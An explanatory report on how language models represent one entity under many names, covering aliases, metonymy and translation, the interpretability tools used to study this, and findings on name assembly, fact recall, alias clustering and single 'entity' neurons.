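# How Language Models Represent One Entity Under Many Names: Aliases, Metonymy and Translation

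## One entity, many names: the question and the tools

Most things that people write about have more than one name. English-language newspapers alternate between "the United States", "America" and "the USA" for the same country, while Chinese papers write 美国 and Russian papers write США. "Washington" can mean the US government, the capital city, a state on the Pacific coast or the first president, so it only sometimes belongs on this list. Human readers sort this out without noticing. A language model, which is trained to predict the next piece of a text, starts from strings of characters, and "America" and 美国 have no characters in common. Researchers examine the numbers that the model computes as it processes text to find out whether it ends up with one internal representation of the country, several linked ones or a separate one for each name.

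The answer matters to anyone checking whether a model secretly favours a particular state, company or person. An auditor might search the model for whatever becomes active on "the United States" and find nothing suspicious. If the model handles "Washington" or 美国 by another route, the search could miss favouritism that appears only with those names.

### Aliases, metonyms, translations and scripts

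An entity is a particular person, place, organization or state. A mention is one occurrence of its name in a text, and the surface form is the string of characters used in that mention. One surface form usually counts as the canonical name, which in practice is the title of the entity's Wikipedia article. In this report's running example, the canonical name is "United States".

An alias is another name for the same entity. Replacing "the United States" with "America" in a sentence about population or tariffs doesn't change whether the sentence is true. A metonym is the name of one thing used to refer to a related thing. In "Washington imposed new tariffs", "Washington" means the US government, and "the United States" could replace it. In "Washington is smaller than Chicago", it means the city, and the same replacement makes the sentence false. So a model should treat "America" and "the United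 States" as one entity almost everywhere, but should connect "Washington" with the government only in some sentences.

Both categories are less clear-cut than this suggests. Metonymy can use a country's own name as well as its capital's. In "the United States signed the treaty", the country's name stands for a handful of officials. An alias in one language may also not be an alias in another. Spanish speakers, for example, normally use *América* to mean the whole of the Americas.

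A translation is the entity's name in another language. The United Nations Group of Experts on Geographical Names, in its *Liste des noms de pays du GENUNG* (2023), gives the United States as Соединенные Штаты Америки in Russian and 美利坚合众国 in Chinese. In everyday writing, people usually use США, the Russian initials, and 美国, a contraction of the Chinese name. Each language therefore has its own set of aliases.

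Writing a name in another script is a narrower change that keeps the sound but uses different characters. For example, the UN list gives two Serbian forms of the name Bosnia and Herzegovina that differ only in script, Босна и Херцеговина and Bosna i Hercegovina. The Russian and Chinese names of the United States combine translation with imitation of the sound. In the Russian name, Соединенные translates "United", while Америки is "America" in Cyrillic letters with a Russian case ending. In the Chinese name, 美利坚 imitates the sound of "American", and 合众国 is a nineteenth-century coinage for "United States".

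Names and entities thus correspond many to many. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, separate the problem into ambiguity (one name, several entities) and variability (one entity, several names), and they put a number on each. For ambiguity they use the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to entity i. A name that always refers to the same entity scores 0. If half the occurrences of "Georgia" in a collection of texts mean the country and half the US state, H equals log 2, the most that two candidates allow.

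They measure variability by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs of names for the entity. "United States" and "United States of America" differ by 11 characters out of 24, or 0.46. "America" and "USA" differ by 7 out of 7, the maximum, while "America" and "Armenia" differ by only 3 out of 7. Grouping names by spelling alone would put "America" with "Armenia" rather than "USA", so a model that connects "America" with "USA" must have learned the connection from how people use the two names.

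### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Typically "America" is one token and "United States" is two. 美国 may be one token or several, depending on how much Chinese text was used to build the vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In Llama-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 numbers.

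These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the list that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Here h_ℓ denotes the hidden states after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ denotes the hidden states within that layer after the attention term is added but before the last term is. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the information at that token and often retrieves facts. Both add to the hidden state rather than replace it, so traces of the original token can survive alongside what the layers add. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix,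 which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next.

Sakata and colleagues examined Llama-2 7B's hidden states for the word "Georgia". At layer 0, where the model has only looked up the token, mentions of the country and the US state were mixed together. By layer 8 the two groups had clearly separated, because the layers in between had used the surrounding words to distinguish the two meanings.

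In models of this type, the hidden state at a word reflects only that word and the text before it, which complicates the measurement. The hidden states at "Washington" are identical at every layer in "Washington denied the report" and "Washington gets humid in July". Sakata and colleagues therefore fed each sentence to the model twice and took the hidden state from the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence once. For names of several tokens, they used the last token ("States" in the running example), because earlier studies had found that information about an entity concentrates there.

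### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. One could collect hidden states from a thousand mentions of "the United States" and a thousand mentions of other countries, train a probe to tell them apart, and test it on "America", which was absent from the training data. If the probe fails, it may have learned to detect the token "States" rather than the country. Success would show that the country's identity is readable from the hidden state, though Barez and colleagues caution that later layers may never use what a probe can read. To check whether a probe is merely good at memorizing, they also describe training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how far its accuracy drops.

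The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer hidden state, to list the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Given a Russian sentence that ends just before the country's name, a researcher could check whether "America" ranks high in the middle layers before США becomes the top prediction at the end. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is only roughly true. It also works one token at a time, so a result of "United" could refer to the United Kingdom or the United States.

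Activation patching changes a model's internal activations to see how its output changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt, then repeats the clean run with one component's output replaced by its value from the counterfactual run. The researcher can replace a whole hidden state in the same way. Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of the United States is" and the counterfactual prompt names France instead. If copying the hidden state at the country's name from the counterfactual run changes the answer from Washington to Paris, that hidden state carried the country's identity. In a related method, Patchscopes, the researcher copies a hidden state into a separate prompt designed to draw out its content. Barez and colleagues give the example of the hidden state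 of "United Kingdom", which should lead the model to name London as the largest city.

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into features, which are directions in the hidden states that tend to be active for one recognizable concept. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are the directions and z, the list of their strengths, is almost entirely zeros. The dictionary is often four to eight times as long as the hidden state when researchers study middle layers, so for Llama-2 7B it would hold roughly 16,000 to 33,000 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A feature active on "the United States", "America" and 美国, but not on "Canada", would be a good candidate for a feature of the country. The dictionaries have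 known faults. Some contain several entries for one concept, and sometimes a specific feature absorbs a general one, so that the general feature stays at zero where it ought to be active. A feature for the United States might, for instance, be missing on "USA" because the dictionary has a separate entry for that abbreviation.

### What "the same representation" can mean

A claim that a model represents "America" and "the United States" in the same way can rest on four kinds of evidence:

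- Nearby hidden states. Mentions of the two names produce hidden states that lie closer to each other than to those of other countries. Sakata and colleagues measure this by checking whether mentions of one entity form a cluster of their own.
- Shared features. The same directions, whether from a sparse autoencoder or a probe, are active for both names.
- Interchangeable states. Copying the hidden state of one name into the place of the other leaves the model's output unchanged.
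- Equal answers. The model answers a question the same way whichever name the question contains. This test requires no access to the model's internals.

Two names for the same entity can have quite different hidden states, because a hidden state also encodes the language of the text, the grammar of the sentence and hints about the next word. 美国 in a Chinese sentence and "America" in an English one could therefore lie far apart overall while sharing the one direction that later layers need to retrieve the capital. Conversely, "the United States" and "Canada" appear in similar sentences and may well have similar hidden states, but a model that confused them would get the capital wrong. Sakata and colleagues chose a measure based on whether two names refer to the same entity, because swapping names that are close in meaning can still produce a false statement.

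Shared features are more specific, but the tool that finds them can introduce errors. If a dictionary contains two near-copies of a feature for the United States, one active on "America" and one on "USA", the split may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Finding a shared feature also doesn't show that the model relies on it alone. Barez and colleagues argue that even when researchers find a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, the model may still represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified. Similarly, a model could represent the United States in ways other than the direction researchers have found.

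Swapping hidden states is the most informative of the four tools for an auditor because it comes closer to showing what the model does with a name. The result still depends on where the researcher makes the swap and which output they measure. "Of America" often follows "the United States" and hardly ever follows "America", so a swap could change the next word without changing the answer about the capital. An unchanged answer also needs a control, because by a late layer the model may already have moved the country's identity to other tokens, and replacing the hidden state at the name would then change nothing. The swap from "America" to "the United States" is informative only if a swap to "France", at the same layer and token, does change the answer.

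Getting the same answer under different names is the easiest evidence to collect, but the weakest about what happens inside the model. Training texts give the capital of the United States under each of the country's common English names, so a model could have learned the fact separately for each one. Different answers are also hard to interpret, because a model might identify the same country from 美国 and "America" but then fail at a later step, such as retrieving the fact or producing the answer in Chinese.

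## How a model assembles an entity from the tokens of its name

Neither of the two tokens in "United States" identifies the country by itself. Rarer names break into smaller pieces. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the surname "Mandelbrot" becomes Mand, el, bro and t. The model has to combine a name's tokens before it can retrieve anything about the entity, and it does this mainly at the last token, where the whole name is first available. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A model can't add facts about Seattle at "Space" because it hasn't yet reached "Needle".

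In the usual account, which comes from work on GPT models in 2022 and 2023, early layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token, and MLPs add facts about the entity there. Attention then carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

### Joining the pieces

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) is the most detailed study of the joining step. It artificially split 8,933 English words that Llama-2 7B normally reads as single tokens. Near the top of the network, it compared the hidden state at the end of each split word with that of the intact word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, so the model had more or less recovered the word. "Error", split into "err" and "or", scored only 0.48. A failed join also affects the output.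 Given "advance" followed by "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" began a new word.

Busigin and Pinter then patched activations from successful splits into failed ones. "Po-or" and "err-or" end in the same piece, so at that piece the model can distinguish the two words only through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output between pairs like this moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", the same copy moved it only 1%, while copying the second layer's MLP output moved it 53%. So attention brings in a signal that identifies the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. They found this pattern in twelve models. The process takes one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, the usual method today, and five to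 ten in models with an older method.

Most names are harder cases than these. The experiment needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it excludes words that the tokenizer always splits. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) covers such words and reports that the full word can usually be decoded from the last token after three to five layers, but that 23% of multi-token words never can be. Either the model never forms a single representation of those words or the decoding method misses it. For names, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports strong effects from the earliest attention layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, at the name's last token. Its explanation is that the model is probably recognizing the name and grouping its tokens at that point.

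### Adding the facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the name, which usually cost the model the right answer. Finally they repeated the noisy run while restoring one hidden state h at a time to its original value. The indirect effect of h is the probability that this recovers:

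IE(h) = P(Seattle | noise, h restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs work like a lookup table that takes in a representation of the subject and returns facts about it.

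In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what builds up at the last token of an entity's name. They applied the logit lens there, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included Marvel, Ultron, Stark and armor. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the last token cut the share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

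They also traced how the model retrieves a particular fact about a named entity. For prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the prompt's final token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. In 68% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention layer sent the final token an update in which the answer was the top-ranked word. At the name itself, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The last token of a name thus holds many associations, and attention selects the one relevant to the prompt.

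Neither study compared different names for one subject, so they leave open how a model handles "United States", "America" and "USA", which end in different tokens. The early layers might turn all three into similar inputs, so that a single MLP lookup would work for all of them. Or the model might have learned a separate lookup for each name, with each producing much the same facts.

The account may also fit some models better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the noise experiment on 17 models. GPT and Llama models behaved as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the last token of the name had more effect than the MLPs. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store facts in attention, but it is hard to separate storing facts from joining the pieces of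 a name. Their final test zeroed the attention outputs, which also cuts the last token off from the earlier pieces and could leave the MLPs without a complete name to look up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also found a strong effect from early attention in GPT-J, but its further tests suggested that this attention wasn't an important part of recall.

### Regenerating a name from one hidden state

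Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a hidden state contains the name itself. They take the hidden state z at the last token of a name in a news sentence, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and insert it at the model's input, where the numbers for an ordinary token would go. With it they insert a task vector θ, a list of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts θ to maximize

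log P(name | z, θ)

and leaves the model unchanged. Every name taken from a given layer shares one θ, so θ acts as an instruction to write out whichever name z came from. An output counts as correct only if it matches the original string exactly.

Morand and colleagues tested Pythia and Phi, two families of small models with up to about seven billion parameters. Given only z and θ, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names. When the input also included the original sentence, so that the model could copy the name from it, Phi-2 reproduced 93%. As a control, the researchers trained new task vectors to reproduce random three-token sequences from the same texts. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these without the sentence and 19% with it.

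The gap between 93% and 19% is the better evidence that models treat names as units. Without the sentence, random sequences are at a disadvantage because they are rare, and rarity also lowers performance on names. With the sentence, the model only had to find the right token and copy it along with the two before it. It mostly failed to do this for random sequences, yet it copied names correctly even though their lengths varied. The control doesn't rule out that capital letters helped the model identify where names begin.

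Frequency in the training data mattered more than the number of tokens. A common name of several tokens could often be recovered whole, as if it were a single vocabulary entry, while rare names often could not. Recovery worked best from the hidden states of the middle layers.

The last token does not, in general, store the whole name. Even the best models failed on about a third of names without the sentence, and averaging the hidden states of all the name's tokens improved the score. Morand and colleagues could train an artificial vector to encode almost any name, so lack of room isn't the reason. A model that can look back at the text has little need to store the spelling. However, averaging hurt performance when a simple linear map was used to get from a landmark's hidden state to its country's. The map, trained on 50 examples, reached 74% exact match, and averaged states did worse than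 last-token states. The last token therefore looks like the better place to start for an auditor interested in what a model associates with a country.

Exact match is a poor measure for aliases because it counts "New York City" as an error when the model writes it from the hidden state for "NYC". The 65% is therefore a lower bound on how often the hidden state identifies the entity. Among 20 randomly chosen failures from Phi-2, "Rangoon" came out as "Yangon", the same city's current name, and "Major" as "John Major". Most of the others were real errors, though the model often named a similar entity. For example, the Italian footballer Roberto Mancini became Carlo Mazzone, an Italian football coach.

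Morand and colleagues' Entity Lens applies the same task vectors to any token at any layer, extending the logit lens from single tokens to whole names. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the hidden state at "Lights" gave "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layers 26 and 32. At "landmark", the last layer gave "Eiffel Tower". This is consistent with the model converting a nickname into a shared representation of the city, but it is one chosen sentence. Decoding also runs the hidden state through the entire model again, so the link from nickname to city could arise in that second pass. The change in output between layers suggests that the second pass isn't the whole explanation.

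### Features for known and unknown names

Some features indicate whether a model knows anything about an entity, whoever or whatever it is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each sparse-autoencoder feature they measured how often it was active at the last token of the name, and computed

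s = (share of known entities) − (share of unknown entities),

with the sign reversed when looking for "unknown" features. They then picked the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest, which excludes a feature that merely detects famous basketball players. The best ones were in the middle layers.

These features are informative but far from perfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature of the two-billion-parameter Gemma was active 53% of the time and the "known" feature 6%. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of that model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. It also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which would interfere with the extraction step that Geva and colleagues described. Effects on refusal were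 weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Features for "can't answer" appear to be on by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

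The reverse intervention worked less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions to get clear effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The model can also recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about that person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write, and some of the "known" features were active.

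A model could plausibly fail to recognize a rare alias of a famous person. Freddie Mercury, for example, was born Farrokh Bulsara. If a model doesn't connect the birth name with the singer, nothing would suppress its default of declining to answer, so it might decline a question about "Farrokh Bulsara" that it answers easily about "Freddie Mercury". An auditor could then mistake a failure to recognize the name for neutrality towards the person.

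Neither group tested aliases, and no one else appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence is an example from Ferrando and colleagues, in which the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", but a misspelling is not an established alternative name that a model could have learned. Sakata and colleagues studied whether mentions of one entity cluster together, not whether these features are active on them. A direct test would take people the model knows by their usual names, substitute their aliases, and record both the features and the answers. It would have to label people as "known" based on their usual names. Otherwise, it would count a person whose alias the model fails to recognize as unknown, and would miss the cases it was meant to find.

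## Whether aliases of one entity cluster together

The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia also appears in English texts as "Taugrés". Sakata and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states for different names of one entity cluster together, using about 160,000 English sentences and five models: GPT-2, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Two years earlier, in *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models*, Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues (2023) had asked the same question about models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. The five newer models see only the text before a name, which is why the later study used the repeated sentences described earlier.

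The sentences came from a public dataset that links each name to the entity it refers to. The researchers dropped entities with fewer than five occurrences, which left 7,877 entities and 24,289 different names. Each entity had about three names and 21 sentences on average. Only 602 of the names were ambiguous, but they accounted for 30,082 sentences.

### How hard a name is

The difficulty of an ambiguous name is the entropy H defined earlier. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times in the dataset and to the Ohio River 12 times, so H is 0.22 (using natural logarithms). "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, so H is 1.20, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four candidates.

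For entities with several names, difficulty is the average edit distance described earlier:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ L(mᵢ, mⱼ) / max(|mᵢ|, |mⱼ|).

The sum runs over all pairs of the entity's n names, L is the number of edits, and |m| is a name's length. Turning "USA" into "United States" takes 11 edits, because the U and the S stay, the A changes, and ten characters are added. Dividing by the 13 characters of the longer name gives a distance of 0.85. "America" and "United States" are also 11 edits apart, while "America" and "USA" have the maximum distance of 1. With these three names, the United States has D = 0.90, near the top of the scale.

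Adding "United States of America" to the list lowers D to 0.79, because the long name contains two of the others. An entity's difficulty therefore depends on which of its names are in the dataset. D also weights each name equally, however often people use it.

### Scoring the clusters

Sakata and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all mentions of an entity to get a central point, then assigned every mention in the dataset to the nearest central point. For an entity e, let C(e) be the mentions that really refer to it and K(e) the mentions that ended up nearest to its central point. Then

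purity(e) = |K(e) ∩ C(ê)| / |K(e)|,

inverse purity(e) = |K(e) ∩ C(e)| / |C(e)|,

where ê is the entity with the most mentions in K(e), normally e itself. Purity falls when other entities' mentions get into the cluster, and inverse purity falls when the entity's own mentions end up elsewhere. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · purity · inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

Suppose a dataset has ten mentions of the United States, seven as "United States" and three as "USA", and five mentions of Canada. All three "USA" mentions are nearer to Canada's central point. The cluster for the United States then contains seven mentions, all correct, so its purity is 1. Its inverse purity is 7/10, because three mentions are missing, and its F1 is 0.82. Canada's cluster contains eight mentions, five of them correct, so its purity is 5/8. Its inverse purity is 1 and its F1 is 0.77.

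An entity's names can form separate clumps and still give a high F1. If the "USA" mentions formed a clump separate from "United States" but still nearer to the country's central point than to any other, the score would be 1. With almost 8,000 entities, some mentions of a widely scattered entity would usually fall nearer to another entity's central point, but an entity with several linked clumps could still score well. The score also counts mentions rather than names. If 5% of an entity's mentions use a rare alias and the model gets them all wrong, inverse purity is still 0.95. To check for favouritism that appears only under a rare name, an auditor would need the score for that name alone.

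In thousands of dimensions, F1 can also be high when the vectors carry no information about the entities. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random numbers, F1 was 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, higher than the 0.93 for Llama-2 7B's real hidden states. Each mention is included in the average that defines its entity's central point, so it pulls that point slightly towards itself. Among random points in so many dimensions, that slight pull is enough to make its own entity's central point the nearest.

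To avoid this, the researchers reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions in which labelled groups differ most. Llama-2 7B scored 0.91, compared with 0.01 for random numbers in 20 dimensions.

LDA uses the entity labels to choose its directions, so it could create some of the separation itself. The random numbers don't rule this out, because Sakata and colleagues generated them directly in 20 dimensions instead of reducing them from 4,096. I expect chance patterns to explain little of the 0.91 score, since there are so many mentions and so few directions to choose. Fitting LDA on some mentions and scoring others would test this directly, but the researchers describe held-out data only for a separate probe.

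LDA can find 20 directions in which "America" and "USA" are close together even if the two names are far apart in the rest of the hidden state. A good score is therefore evidence that the names share part of their representation, which is what an auditor looking for a country's feature needs. It is weaker evidence that their entire hidden states are similar.

### What the five models do with names

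The researchers plotted F1 against difficulty and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the average F1 with easy and hard cases weighted equally. The table gives the score at each model's best layer, along with the score for variable names at the last layer. FastText is an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

| Representation | Ambiguous names, best layer | Variable names, best layer | Variable names, last layer |
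|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 | – |
| One random list per name | 0.38 | 0.41 | – |
| A new random list per mention | 0.67 | 0.00 | – |

On variable names, the four larger models clearly beat every baseline. GPT-2 barely beats FastText, so most of its score could come from the names alone rather than the sentence. Even a random list for each name scores 0.41, because many mentions of an entity repeat the same name.

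All five models did notably worse on entities with a variability above 0.8, such as Saski Baskonia, whose F1 in Llama-2 7B was 0.5. The three short names of the United States would put it in this range too, but it might not score similarly. Training texts mention the United States far more often than a Spanish basketball team, so a model has had many more chances to learn that "America" and "USA" go together. Morand and colleagues found that frequency strongly affected how well models could regenerate a name. Edit distance also doesn't distinguish between kinds of alias, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that initialisms such as "NYT" are especially likely to change a model's answer.

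The scores for ambiguous names are higher, but so is the baseline. A new random list for every mention scores 0.67, because the researchers group the mentions by name for this test and each name has only a few candidate entities. Anything that makes two occurrences of a name differ can therefore raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with the entity. At layer 0, before the models have used any context, GPT-2 scores 0.54 and the others score 0.38, probably because GPT-2 adds information about a token's position at the start and the others don't. The larger models' scores of 0.88 or 0.89 are still good against this baseline, but GPT-2's 0.80 is less impressive.

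The evidence that the two Georgias separate between layers 0 and 8 of Llama-2 7B is a UMAP plot. UMAP draws high-dimensional points on a flat map by keeping near neighbours close. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of such methods, warns that their maps can suggest clusters that aren't in the data. Here, Llama-2 7B's AUC for all ambiguous names supports the map, rising from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8.

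### Why the names drift apart again

In Llama-2 7B, the score for variable names rises from 0.29 at layer 0 to 0.82 at layer 8, then falls to 0.64 at layer 32. Scores for the other large models also peak early and then decline. A linear probe that Sakata and colleagues trained to identify the entity performed best at about the same depth, a fifth of the way through the model, with an F1 of around 0.9. Their split didn't ensure that any aliases were left out of the probe's training data, so this doesn't show that a probe trained on one name would work on another.

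Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with identifying the entity in later layers. The scores for ambiguous names fit this explanation because they hardly fall, and Llama-2 7B still scores 0.88 at its last layer. Which Georgia a sentence is about affects the next word, so keeping the two apart until the last layer is useful for prediction. Keeping "United States" and "USA" together is less useful, since "of America" can follow only the first. An auditor using the same search at both layers could therefore find an alias at layer 8 and miss it at layer 32.

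Sakata and colleagues also compared models with each other. They measured the distances between mentions in each model's best layer and checked whether pairs that were close in one model were close in another. The Llama and Mistral models resembled each other more than they resembled GPT-2. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares a broader range of models and finds that, on two of its measures, alignment on inputs about entities is high in early layers and declines with depth. Neither result shows whether aliases cluster together, since two models could both keep "America" and "USA" apart in the same way.

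### From clusters to answers

Llama-2 7B answered questions about organizations less consistently when their names clustered badly. Cao and colleagues had found in 2022 that replacing "The U.S." with "America" in a prompt about the capital could change a model's prediction. Sakata and colleagues followed this up with 20 organizations that had similar names (D below 0.3) and 20 that had dissimilar ones (D above 0.7). They had Llama-2 7B complete sentences about when each organization was founded and where its headquarters is, then measured how often the model gave its most common answer for that organization. The average was 71% for similar names and 39% for dissimilar ones.

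The gap is large, but it relates answers to spelling, and the link through hidden states is only presumed. The researchers didn't report how well these 40 organizations clustered. Similar names share tokens, so a model could give them the same answer without having identified the organization. The dissimilar group may also contain more obscure organizations, about which the model was guessing whichever name was used.

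Some of the inconsistent answers were close to each other. The model dated the founding of the "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and that of the "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845. It gave 1934 for "Red Crescent Society" and 1919 for "Red Crescent". Sakata and colleagues conclude that the model retains the approximate period even when the exact year changes with the name. If so, counting exact matches understates how much the model's representations of the two names have in common.

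In their other experiment, they copied the hidden state of a mention in Llama-2 13B over the "X" in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", which followed ten worked examples. One option was the right entity and the other was the entity with the closest hidden states, which made the choice fairly hard. For example, San Diego was paired with San Francisco, and Tesla with Nissan. With hidden states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Layer 4 gave the best results.

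So the hidden state carries information that the model can use to pick out the entity. It is harder to tell how much of that information is about the entity and how much is about its name. An early hidden state for "San Diego" may contain enough of the token "Diego" to match the option by spelling. The researchers don't report separate accuracy for mentions whose name differs from the one in the option, which are the cases that would test aliases. Entities with better-separated clusters got more correct answers, but the correlation was only 0.18.

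Better clustering isn't necessarily desirable, either. As Sakata and colleagues point out, a model that gave every mention of an entity the same hidden state would get a perfect score, but it would lose any other information those states carried. They add that some overlap between entities may be useful, for instance if painters, musicians and novelists share a region because they are all artists. A score below 1 can therefore mean either that the model has confused two entities or that their hidden states overlap because they encode something the entities have in common.

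The test can detect confusion between Barack and Michelle Obama only if both are in the dataset. The test also covers only English, so it can't show whether "Tokyo" and 東京 cluster together.

### Single neurons in newer models

The five models date from 2019 to 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the clustering test on newer ones. The closest work is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), which looked for a single neuron that responds to one entity under all its names. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP, which detects a pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed direction in response. The search covered 200 popular entities in seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B.

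For each entity they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, its distance from the neuron's average on unrelated prompts in standard deviations. They then ranked the neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

which rewards a neuron for responding strongly and equally to every prompt about the entity. They call the top neuron the "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these cells were in the first six of 28 layers.

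Some of the cells matter for recall. When the researchers multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing an entity's cell had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", set the hidden state at that position to that of an average entity, and activated the named entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's cell. They chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity, so 63% is probably somewhat high.

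The evidence on aliases is thinner. In Qwen2.5-7B, "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" shared a neuron. The names for "Paris" in several scripts also shared one, as did most variants of "Barack Obama". The FBI result is the most useful for English aliases because the two names have no word in common. But the test covered only three entities, and the result doesn't carry over well to other model families. When Yona and colleagues tried alternative names in four of them, the top neuron was the same 50% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, 40% in Mistral 7B, and 30% in OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B, with only ten attempts per type of test. Even 30% is far above chance, because each model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons.

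Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1, both scored 0.83 for variable names in the clustering test. A model seems able to cluster an entity's names without relying on a single neuron for all of them. If so, not finding such a neuron would give an auditor poor evidence that the model has failed to recognize an alias.

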